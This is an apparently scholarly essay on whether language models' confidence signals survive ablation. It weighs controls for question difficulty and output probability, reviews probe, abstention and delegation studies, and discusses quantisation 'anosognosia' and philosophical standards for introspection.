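Suppose a signal has a correlation of 0.55 with error, and output confidence has correlations of −0.6 with the signal and −0.7 with error. The partial correlation between the signal and error, controlling for output confidence, is $(0.55 - 0.42)/\sqrt{0.64 \times 0.51}$, or 0.23, which is less than half the original correlation.

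Real probes show drops of about this size. *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) trained linear probes to predict a model's loss at each token of Wikipedia text, where loss is the negative log-probability the model gave the actual next token. The correlations use ranks, so only the order of the values matters. In GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, these correlations remained after each control was added:

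| Controls | Correlation between probe and loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.549 |
| Top token's probability | 0.283 |
| The same, plus the length of the hidden-state vector | 0.282 |
| The same, plus the entropy of the output | 0.196 |

Across 13 models, controlling for the top probability and the vector's length removed 57.7% of the raw correlation on average. The reduction was 21.1% in Gemma 3 1B and between 48.6% and 75.8% in the other 12.

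Some correlation often remained. In a stricter test, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict loss from GPT-2's last layer and also controlled for that network's predictions. This cut the partial correlation at layer 8 from 0.288 to 0.140. A middle layer can therefore hold information about errors that the tested predictors could not recover from the end of the network.

How much of the correlation remains depends on the model. With the first two controls, it was 0.313 in Mistral 7B but 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a similar shape. Under the stricter test, Llama's correlation was about zero (−0.002). A confidence signal that survives damage in Llama 3.1 8B may therefore well be a copy of its output confidence, which matters because the model is a popular choice for ablation and probing experiments.

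These figures may overstate the problem for question answering. Token loss and the top token's probability come from the same distribution, so they are bound to be closely related. Whether a whole answer is right depends less directly on the probability of any one token, so researchers need to measure the overlap on their own task.

Damage can also make output confidence a worse control. In the earlier example, suppose that damage to the final layers scrambles the output. The signal's correlation with error falls from 0.55 to 0.40, while output confidence's correlation weakens to −0.2 with the signal and −0.3 with error. The partial correlation between the signal and error, controlling for output confidence, is now $(0.40 - 0.06)/\sqrt{0.96 \times 0.91}$, or 0.36, compared with 0.23 before the damage. The signal appears more independent of output confidence, even though it predicts errors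 less well.

A researcher can control for the output confidence of both the damaged and the intact model. Controlling for the intact model's confidence shows whether the signal just copies what the output probability would have been without the damage.

### The probe detects a mistake in the text

If a damaged model writes a false statement, a probe at a later token may respond as it would if someone else had written the statement. Detecting an error already in the text differs from predicting whether the model is about to fail.

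Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, separated detecting an error from predicting failure in arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10, and let the model continue. They trained a linear probe to tell corrupted problems from clean ones, then tested whether the same probe predicted failure, defined as a wrong final answer to a corrupted problem whose clean version the model had solved.

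| Model | AUROC, detecting the planted error | AUROC, predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 0.989 | 0.50 |

When Goel and colleagues trained the probe to detect four types of error and tested it on a fifth, its AUROC stayed above 0.91. Its performance also did not depend on having seen the same problem in training. But it could not predict which of the corrupted problems the model would fail because of the error.

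In the two Qwen3-4B rows, switching on written reasoning lowered the model's accuracy on corrupted problems from 27.9% to 1.2%. The probe's AUROC barely changed because the probe was detecting the planted errors, which were the same in both versions. The stable AUROC therefore doesn't show that an internal error signal survived the loss of task performance.

The result for failure is less certain than the result for detection. Without written reasoning, the four models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and only those problems could count as failures. Each model produced 258 answers in total across three conditions. If these were split equally, at most about 27 problems per model were eligible, which gives a 95% margin of at least ±0.13 around an AUROC of 0.5. With written reasoning, Qwen3-4B solved only 12.8% of the clean problems, so its result is even less certain. The comparison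 group also seems to mix problems that the model solved despite the error with ones it could not solve even without the error.

Goel and colleagues also did not train this probe to predict failure, and a different probe on the same hidden states might have done better. Their study shows that a probe can detect errors almost perfectly without usefully predicting failure, so researchers cannot infer one from the other.

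For a probe that reads the end of a damaged model's answer, the control is to give the same question and answer to the intact model and apply the probe to its hidden states. If these separate right answers from wrong ones equally well, reading the text is enough to explain the signal. A P(IK) probe avoids this particular problem because it reads the question before there is an answer.

A probe may also detect the damage itself, as Ferrara's probes did when they distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones. A model's reports of internal damage raise a similar doubt. Singh and colleagues repeated an experiment by Lindsey at Anthropic, in which researchers add a vector for some concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects a change. They added a condition that left the activations alone but put odd instructions in the prompt, such as one telling the model that it was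 obsessed with a particular topic.

Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma 3 27B detected some real interventions on their activations and rarely reported one in normal runs. But they also reported interventions when only the prompt was strange. When Singh and colleagues added "textual manipulation" as a third possible response, neither model could reliably distinguish it from an intervention on its activations. The models' original success may therefore have come from a general ability to detect that something was unusual.

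An ablation study can test whether a confidence signal only detects damage by computing two AUROCs for it. The first measures how well the signal distinguishes damaged runs from intact runs, and the second measures how well it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones within the damaged runs. If a signal scored 0.98 on the first and 0.50 on the second, a user could use it to tell that the model is damaged, but not to choose which answers to trust.

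### Confidence is easier to read than an answer

The same amount of noise can ruin a model's answer and leave its confidence signal mostly intact, because a confidence probe only has to separate two groups. To answer correctly, the model has to score the right answer above every alternative, after the noise has passed through later layers that can't adjust to it.

Suppose that confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that their means are 3 apart, so d′ is 3. The difference between one score from each group then has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The chance that the right answer has the higher score is therefore

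$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If noise doubles the standard deviation, d′ is halved to 1.5, and AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.86.

Now let the model choose an answer from $N$ options. The score of the right option has a mean of d′, and the scores of the wrong options have a mean of 0. The model is right when the right option has the highest score, which happens with probability

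$$P(\text{right}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(x - d')\, \Phi(x)^{N-1}\, dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density, and $\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the chance that all the wrong options score below $x$. The effect of halving d′ depends strongly on the number of options.

| Options | Accuracy, d′ = 3 | Accuracy, d′ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

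With two options, accuracy equals AUROC. With 1,000 options, the highest of the 999 wrong scores averages about 3.2. The right option can nearly match that when its mean score is 3, but seldom when its mean is 1.5. This drop in the mean cuts accuracy to about an eighth of its original value, while the confidence probe keeps about three quarters of its above-chance AUROC. This happens even though the noise is identical and no mechanism protects either signal.

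Most confidence signals have an AUROC below 0.98, and the same noise would reduce a more typical 0.80 to 0.66. The calculation also treats the wrong options as independent and equally plausible, whereas a real model can assign negligible probability to most of its vocabulary. The calculation shows that equal damage can produce unequal losses, but not that this happened in any particular experiment.

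Some evidence suggests that probes can read information about an answer that the model's output doesn't express. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) uses a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and the model receives a proposed final position. The wrong positions are the correct endpoints of other puzzles, so a classifier that sees only the proposed position scores 0.500, which is chance. On short paths, the model's output margin scored 0.59 and a probe on its hidden states scored 0.70. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which the paper treats as essentially a null result.

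Probes can lose their advantage when the answer is visible. In the same paper, ten features of the answer text matched or beat hidden-state probes when the model wrote its answers freely. The paper also reports that rough rules for marking answers right or wrong can create a false probe signal, and that this signal can carry over to new data.

An answer probe at the same layer controls for the possibility that confidence and answers are not equally easy to read from the hidden state. Each question comes with two candidate answers in random order, and the probe has to identify the correct one from the hidden state. It should use the same token position and number of training examples as the confidence probe. If one probe is frozen, the other should be too. A text-only classifier should also be tested on the task, in case the correct candidates are simply more familiar names.

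If the answer probe survives as well as the confidence probe does, the damage has probably stopped the answer information from reaching the output, and confidence is not unusual in surviving. If the answer probe falls to chance while confidence still predicts the damaged model's errors, ease of reading is a poor explanation for why confidence survived.

The two probes will usually start at different levels, so comparing their AUROCs directly can mislead. Converting each AUROC with $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$ puts them on one scale. In the example, a fall from 0.98 to 0.86 and a fall from 0.80 to 0.66 both cut d′ roughly in half.

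An answer probe can also expose a false confidence signal. Suppose damage makes a model choose option A on every question, so that it is right exactly when A is correct. If the hidden state still contains the correct option, a refitted confidence probe can learn to give high scores when that option is A and low scores otherwise. It would predict the model's errors perfectly by reading the correct answer, without any information about how well the processing was going.

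This concern arises in multiple-choice tests. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* found that the hidden states it studied contained the correct option, and it added that option to the baseline as a control. A researcher testing a damaged model should add the same control and check whether the confidence signal still predicts errors among questions with the same correct letter.

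Several of these explanations may each account for part of a surviving signal, so a researcher should test the controls separately and then combine the text features, intact score and output confidences in one baseline. The signal adds information only if adding it to this baseline improves predictions of the damaged model's errors on new questions.

| Explanation | Prediction for the damaged model | Control |
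|---|---|---|
| Question difficulty | The question's text or the intact model's score predicts errors just as well | Text-only classifier, intact score, and right and wrong runs of the same question |
| Output probability under another name | The signal adds little among answers with equal output confidence | Partial correlation, controlling for the output confidence of both models |
| A mistake in the text, or the damage itself | The signal detects the mistake or damage but predicts failure at about chance | Separate AUROCs for detection and failure, and the same text given to the intact model |
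| Confidence is easier to read | An answer probe survives about as well as the confidence probe | Two-option answer probe at the same layer, compared in d′ |

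## Judging whether a surviving signal is self-monitoring

A confidence signal could survive an ablation and pass every control without showing that the model monitors itself. Self-monitoring means having a signal that depends on how the model's own processing is going and changes when that processing fails. The argument from survival to self-monitoring needs five premises:

1. The damage caused the errors.
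2. The signal separates the damaged model's right answers from its wrong ones.
3. Question difficulty, output probability and other simple explanations do not account for that.
4. The signal depends on the processing whose success it tracks.
5. The model uses the signal.

The first four would show that the model contains a signal of the right kind. The fifth matters because a researcher could read such a signal with a probe even if the signal had no effect on anything the model does.

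To show that the damage caused the errors, a researcher counts the answers that change from right to wrong and subtracts the number that would change without the damage. It also matters which process failed. Damage to late layers can garble an answer that earlier layers retrieved correctly. If a P(IK) probe's score stays high in that case, it is accurate about the retrieval and wrong only about the output. A researcher can check for this by asking the same questions as multiple choice. If the damaged model picks the right options, it still has the facts, so its high confidence is not a failure to detect their loss.

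The flipped-item test addresses the second premise, but no study found so far applies it to a heavily ablated language model. Testing can make simple explanations less likely but can't rule them out, because an untried baseline might still match the signal. The last two premises raise harder problems.

### Why survival can count against monitoring

A confidence signal can monitor a model's processing only if it depends on that processing, so it should not survive unchanged when the processing fails. A signal that doesn't depend on the damaged processing will survive the damage, but it can't monitor that processing.

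An unchanged level of confidence is therefore evidence against self-monitoring, while preserved discrimination is evidence for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that confidence stays level after severe damage in 10% of cases if the signal monitors the damaged processing, and in 90% of cases if it is independent. Starting from even odds, an unchanged level lowers the probability of monitoring to

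$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90} = 10\%$$

Suppose also that the damaged model's scores beat the intact model's on flipped items 60% of the time if the signal monitors the processing, and 5% of the time if it does not. Starting again from even odds, that result would raise the probability of monitoring to 0.60/0.65, or 92%.

The first figure is 10% rather than zero because damage can break a monitor along with the task. A real monitor might get stuck, or respond oddly to activations unlike any in training. An unchanged signal level is therefore stronger evidence about the damaged model than about the intact one, which may have had a working monitor until the ablation.

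If a confidence signal still separates right answers from wrong ones after the model's performance is destroyed, this is evidence of self-monitoring only if the signal also identifies the new errors on flipped items, which the model answered correctly before the damage and incorrectly after it. A signal that doesn't depend on whatever was damaged can still predict errors the model was already making.

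### First-order and second-order accounts

A signal can depend on the task's processing in two ways. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, adopt a distinction from Fleming and Daw's work on human confidence. On a first-order account, confidence comes directly from the evidence behind the decision, so strong evidence for an answer is itself high confidence in it. On a second-order account, another process evaluates the decision, either alongside the process that made it or afterwards, and may use different evidence.

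A small model shows how differently the two respond to damage. Suppose each question has two options, A and B. The evidence $x$ follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 if A is right or −1 if B is right. The system answers A when $x$ is positive. First-order confidence is the probability, given $x$, that this answer is right:

$$c_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|x|}}$$

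If $x$ is 0.5, the answer is A and confidence is 0.73. First-order confidence cannot fall below 0.5, because the system always picks the option that the evidence favours.

For the second-order version, add a separate reading $y$ of the same question, with its own noise. Confidence in answer A is now

$$c_2 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2y}}$$

and confidence in answer B is $1 - c_2$. If the system answers A but $y$ is −1, confidence is only 0.12. The system can judge that the answer it has just given is probably wrong.

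Now let damage triple the noise in $x$ and leave $y$ alone, with both confidence formulas unchanged.

| | Intact | Damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| First-order confidence, mean | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| First-order confidence, AUROC | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Second-order confidence, mean | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Second-order confidence, AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |

First-order confidence rises as accuracy falls, because the extra noise produces more extreme values of $x$, which the old formula treats as strong evidence. This is one possible reason some ablations raise a probe's output. First-order confidence still partly distinguishes correct answers from errors, because it is computed from the same damaged evidence that now determines the answers. Second-order confidence falls because $y$ contradicts more of the answers, but it detects errors as well as before.

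The second-order pattern is the best case for a monitor that still works after task performance is destroyed. It also shows that a monitor can be independent of the damaged evidence if it takes the answer as an input. A signal at the newline after the answer could work this way, but a P(IK) probe cannot, because it is applied to the question before there is an answer to evaluate.

A sceptic might still call $y$ a second opinion instead of a monitor. Using $y$ alone as the answer would be correct on 84% of the questions, so the damaged system contains better answers than the ones it gives, and confidence only measures whether $y$ agrees with the given answer. The answer probe described earlier would show this. Whether this counts as monitoring is partly a question of definition, but the signal would help users catch errors either way.

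### Shared circuits as "uncertainty introspection"

Teplica and colleagues found that accuracy and their probe's output depend largely on the same layers. They suggest that a model's confidence may come mainly from "uncertainty introspection" on its question-answering process rather than from separate reasoning about uncertainty. They present this as another example of the introspective behaviour that earlier researchers reported in other settings.

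The finding supports the premise that the signal depends on the processing it tracks. If the signal only measured how obscure a question looks, using separate circuits, it should not have changed so often along with the layers that produce the answer.

But a first-order account, in which no part of the model examines another, also predicts shared circuits. An engine produces both motion and noise, and a mechanic can tell from the noise that the engine is failing even if the car has no fault detector. Similarly, the layers that retrieve a fact may leave a trace of how well the retrieval went, and the researchers' probe may be the only thing that reads it. A circuit that processes uncertainty signals from the answering circuits would be closer to a second-order monitor, but Teplica and colleagues list that possibility as an alternative to their hypothesis.

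"Introspection" is therefore a stronger word than the result requires. The experiments did not test whether the model uses the signal. They also did not test whether the probe separates a damaged model's right answers from its wrong ones, because the ablation tests averaged over questions, and causal tracing examined each question separately but left every layer working.

### Do models use their confidence to abstain?

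Kumaran and colleagues directly tested whether undamaged models use their confidence signals. They first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and recorded the probability it gave its chosen option, rescaled to match its accuracy. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. In the prompt, they warned that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one.

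GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. To find out what predicted this, the researchers fitted

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C\,\text{confidence} + \beta_D\,\text{difficulty})$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Difficulty was the model's success rate over 20 runs with the options in different orders. Confidence from the first round was by far the best predictor. In a fuller model, its effect was about ten times that of difficulty, of how easily Wikipedia yielded relevant text, or of any measure of the question's meaning. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its earlier confidence was about 77%.

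However, GPT-4o made poor use of the signal when deciding whether to abstain. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions, but abstaining raised its accuracy on the remaining questions only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Accuracy should have risen much more if the model had abstained mainly on its likely errors. Assuming its answers would otherwise have been the same, it would have got about 60% of the skipped questions right.

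To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This effect is large but hard to interpret because of how they built the steering vector. To capture confidence as it operates when abstaining is possible, they contrasted correct answers that the model strongly preferred to abstaining with correct answers that it preferred only slightly. The vector may therefore also contain a general tendency to answer, in which case adding it would reduce abstention regardless of its effect on confidence.

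The mediation analysis, which divides the effect among possible routes, does not remove this doubt. It attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the answers. But the model abstains when the abstain option is the most probable, so this shift is nearly the same as the outcome. A vector from the first round, when the model could not abstain, would give a cleaner test.

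The evidence for a second-order signal comes from a separate run in which Kumaran and colleagues asked each model how likely its earlier answer was to be correct. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the output probabilities did. Yet in all four models tested, they helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the output probabilities and question difficulty. The decision to abstain therefore seems to draw on something that the output probabilities don't capture. Kumaran and colleagues consider this consistent with a second-order account but not proof of one. That seems right, because two noisy readings of a single first-order signal could also each improve the prediction.

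### Do models delegate the questions they would get wrong?

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used a game in which a model answers a question or passes it to a teammate. The model first sees a record of the teammate's past results, and its goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. It never has to state its confidence, so copying how people talk about uncertainty helps little.

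Ackerman tested models released between February 2024 and August 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions. The main measure was the partial correlation between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had got that question right in an earlier test, controlling for surface features such as topic and length. The correlation never exceeded 0.3, but a model with a poor confidence signal scores low on this measure even if it uses the signal well. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the entropy of the model's earlier answer probabilities, the best model reached nearly 0.5. More recent models generally did better.

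Surface cues often predicted delegation at least as well as these internal measures. Ackerman's cues included each model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Some models used cues badly, for example by delegating questions with numerical answers more often even though they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

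In a second game, Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing them that answer, and asked for a different answer. To succeed, a model must predict what it would say. The best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have, and they were not always the models that delegated well. Assessing confidence and predicting one's own answer may therefore be separate abilities.

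The abstention and delegation results make it plausible that intact models use internal confidence, though weakly. They don't show whether damaged models do, because an ablation could leave the signal in place but stop it from affecting the model's decisions. A researcher could give the damaged model an abstain option and compare how often it abstains on flipped items and on questions it still gets right. The test should include some questions with no correct option. If the damaged model fails to abstain on those too, it may have lost the ability to follow the abstention instruction.

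### Accuracy or consistency?

A signal may follow the model's processing faithfully and still miss its errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They trained a linear probe together with an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. They then compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. Consistency was how concentrated the probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

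$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(P)}{\log M}$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy over the $M$ options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, its accuracy is 0.01.

The models were trained to predict accuracy, but on unfamiliar topics their predictions followed consistency more closely. On new medical topics, one model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic questions close to those in training, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. Across all the data, the further a test question was from the training questions, the more closely the predictions followed consistency.

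Yax and colleagues describe consistency tracking as first-person metacognition because it reads a property of the model's current state. They compare accuracy tracking to third-person metacognition, in which the model has learned from its record which topics it is good at, as an outside observer could. They trained new weights, so their results show what training can produce, which may not exist in an untouched model.

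Both kinds of signal have a predictable weakness under ablation. A learned record of past performance describes the intact model, so it is out of date once the model is damaged. If the damage destroys arithmetic, a probe that has learned that the model is good at arithmetic will still give arithmetic questions high confidence scores.

A consistency signal responds to the model's current state, but it detects only some kinds of damage. If damage changes the probabilities of four options from 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% to 28%, 24%, 24% and 24%, consistency falls almost to zero. If damage moves the 97% from the right option to a wrong one, consistency stays at 0.88. Yax and colleagues argue that errors like the second may be undetectable from inside the model, because a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. An ablation study should therefore report how well the signal detects errors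 with concentrated probabilities separately from how well it detects errors with spread-out ones.

### Anosognosia and blindsight

A damaged model whose average confidence stays high while its accuracy collapses resembles a patient with anosognosia, who fails to recognise an impairment caused by brain damage. Such a patient may insist that a paralysed arm moves normally, and nobody would take that confidence as evidence of good self-monitoring.

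Blindsight is roughly the reverse. After damage to the primary visual cortex, some people report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, yet when asked to guess, they can locate or distinguish objects there well above chance. They keep at least some of their visual performance but lose access to it. The equivalent in a language model would be damage that removes the confidence signal but spares the answers.

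In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (October 2026), Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata tested whether models can recognise that they have been quantised. They made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, using several methods, and asked each version whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantised and how many bits its weights had. They used 240 variants of the questions, which differed in wording and in the order of the options.

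The 8-bit models answered much as the 16-bit originals did. Some 4-bit models reported quantisation more often, but the results varied so much between methods that Izawa and colleagues attribute the change to general degradation. Showing a model its own text did not help either.

The activations nonetheless contained the information, even though the model did not report it. Linear probes on the last token of the prompt could tell the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions apart almost perfectly after the first quantised layer, compared with 33% accuracy from guessing.

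Izawa and colleagues then trained one adapter on all three versions to state the number of bits. It reached 100% accuracy on the prompts they had designed, but failed on models quantised by a method not used in training, labelling the 8-bit versions "16-bit". Accuracy also fell sharply when they changed a setting within the same method. The adapter had learned to match traces to labels rather than to recognise quantisation. A confidence probe that works under one kind of ablation could fail under another for the same reason, so an experiment should test several kinds of damage.

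These results concern a model's knowledge of a lasting condition, which is different from its confidence in a particular answer. A person can notice that they are bad at remembering names without knowing anything about neurons. Similarly, a quantised model might be less confident on the questions it now gets wrong, even if it can't report how many bits its weights have.

The clinical analogy also has limits. Izawa and colleagues point out that anosognosia results from damage to monitoring circuits that used to work, whereas language models probably never developed such circuits for their own hardware. They cite clinical studies in which patients regained awareness by watching themselves on video, but the models they tested gained nothing from the equivalent. Patients also live with their impairment and can learn from failed attempts, while an ablated model usually starts each question without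 a record of its earlier mistakes. Doctors identify blindsight partly from patients' reports of what they experience, and a probe's output is not such a report.

According to a review that Izawa and colleagues cite, patients can be unaware of a motor deficit but aware of a visual one, or the reverse. Human self-monitoring therefore seems to consist of several separate abilities. The same could be true of models, so evidence that a model monitors its recall of facts would not show that it monitors its arithmetic.

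### How much introspection would this prove?

Some philosophical doubts would remain even if a signal met all five premises. One is that the signal may be about the question rather than the model. A driver who slows down in fog is responding to the fog, not to her own eyesight. Similarly, low confidence on an obscure question may represent only that few people know the answer. Ablation is especially useful for addressing this doubt because it changes the model and leaves the question the same. If the signal's changes across questions match the damage's effects on the model's answers, the signal cannot be only about the questions.

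The surviving signal could still be an ordinary first-order signal. A weak trace of a fact may cause both a wrong answer and low confidence, without either causing the other and without the model representing that its retrieval has failed. Many philosophers would reserve "introspection" for cases that include such a representation. Lindsey, whose experiments with added concept vectors were described earlier, has suggested that an introspective report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, do so by an internal route, and involve a representation of the state as such. Ablation experiments can test the first three conditions fairly directly, but there is no agreed test for the fourth.

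Language models learn mainly by predicting text that people wrote, so it is unclear why they would develop a general ability to inspect themselves. Training does reward them for spreading probability over several words when the evidence is weak. That explains how useful confidence signals could arise, but it best explains first-order ones.

Some researchers also hold that introspection requires privileged access: a system must be able to learn about itself more easily than an outsider can. Izawa and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues in which models judged the randomness setting used to generate a text no better when the text was their own than when it was another model's. A researcher could apply the same standard to an ablation by training a probe on a different, intact model to predict the damaged model's errors. If that probe did as well as one trained on the damaged model, the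 surviving signal would not give privileged access.

Human confidence may not always meet these demanding standards. Yax and colleagues cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian in which people's confidence in what they saw followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy. That seems an odd reason to deny that people monitor their own perception. The functional definition of self-monitoring avoids this problem by requiring only that the signal depend on the processing and respond to its failure. A signal can meet this definition without showing introspection in the philosophers' sense, let alone consciousness.

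### Three possible results and their verdicts

Suppose an ablation lowers a model's accuracy on 1,000 questions from 0.70 to 0.20, so that 200 answers stay right and 500 change from right to wrong. The researcher measures a frozen probe's scores, then asks the model the questions again with an option to abstain. The table shows three invented outcomes.

| | Unchanged signal | General alarm | Question-by-question signal |
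|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.22 | 0.70 → 0.31 |
| Flipped-item AUROC, intact model's scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Flipped-item AUROC, damaged model's scores | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Abstention on answers still right | 10% → 10% | 10% → 75% | 10% → 25% |
| Abstention on flipped items | 10% → 10% | 10% → 76% | 10% → 70% |

The unchanged signal is evidence against self-monitoring in the damaged model. Any AUROC above 0.5 over all 1,000 questions comes from the 300 errors the model already made before the damage. If the probe reads a layer before the damaged one, the result is not evidence either way.

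In the general alarm case, confidence falls after the damage and the model abstains far more often. A user would learn that something is wrong but not which answers to trust. The model may be detecting its overall condition, but confirming this requires one more test, in which the researcher ablates other components that barely affect accuracy. If confidence falls just as far, the signal reflects unusual activations rather than failure at the task.

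In the question-by-question signal, confidence falls most where the damage did harm, and the model abstains more where its confidence falls. This would support self-monitoring in the functional sense, provided that the signal also beats the combined baseline of text features, intact scores and output confidences. The researcher could test whether the model uses the signal by replacing the confidence information on one question with that from another and checking whether abstention changes to match. The pattern fits both first-order and second-order accounts. To separate them, the researcher could use two-option questions and look for answers that the model rates as less than 50% likely to be right. If those low ratings reliably pick out errors, the model is evaluating its answers with evidence that did not decide them.
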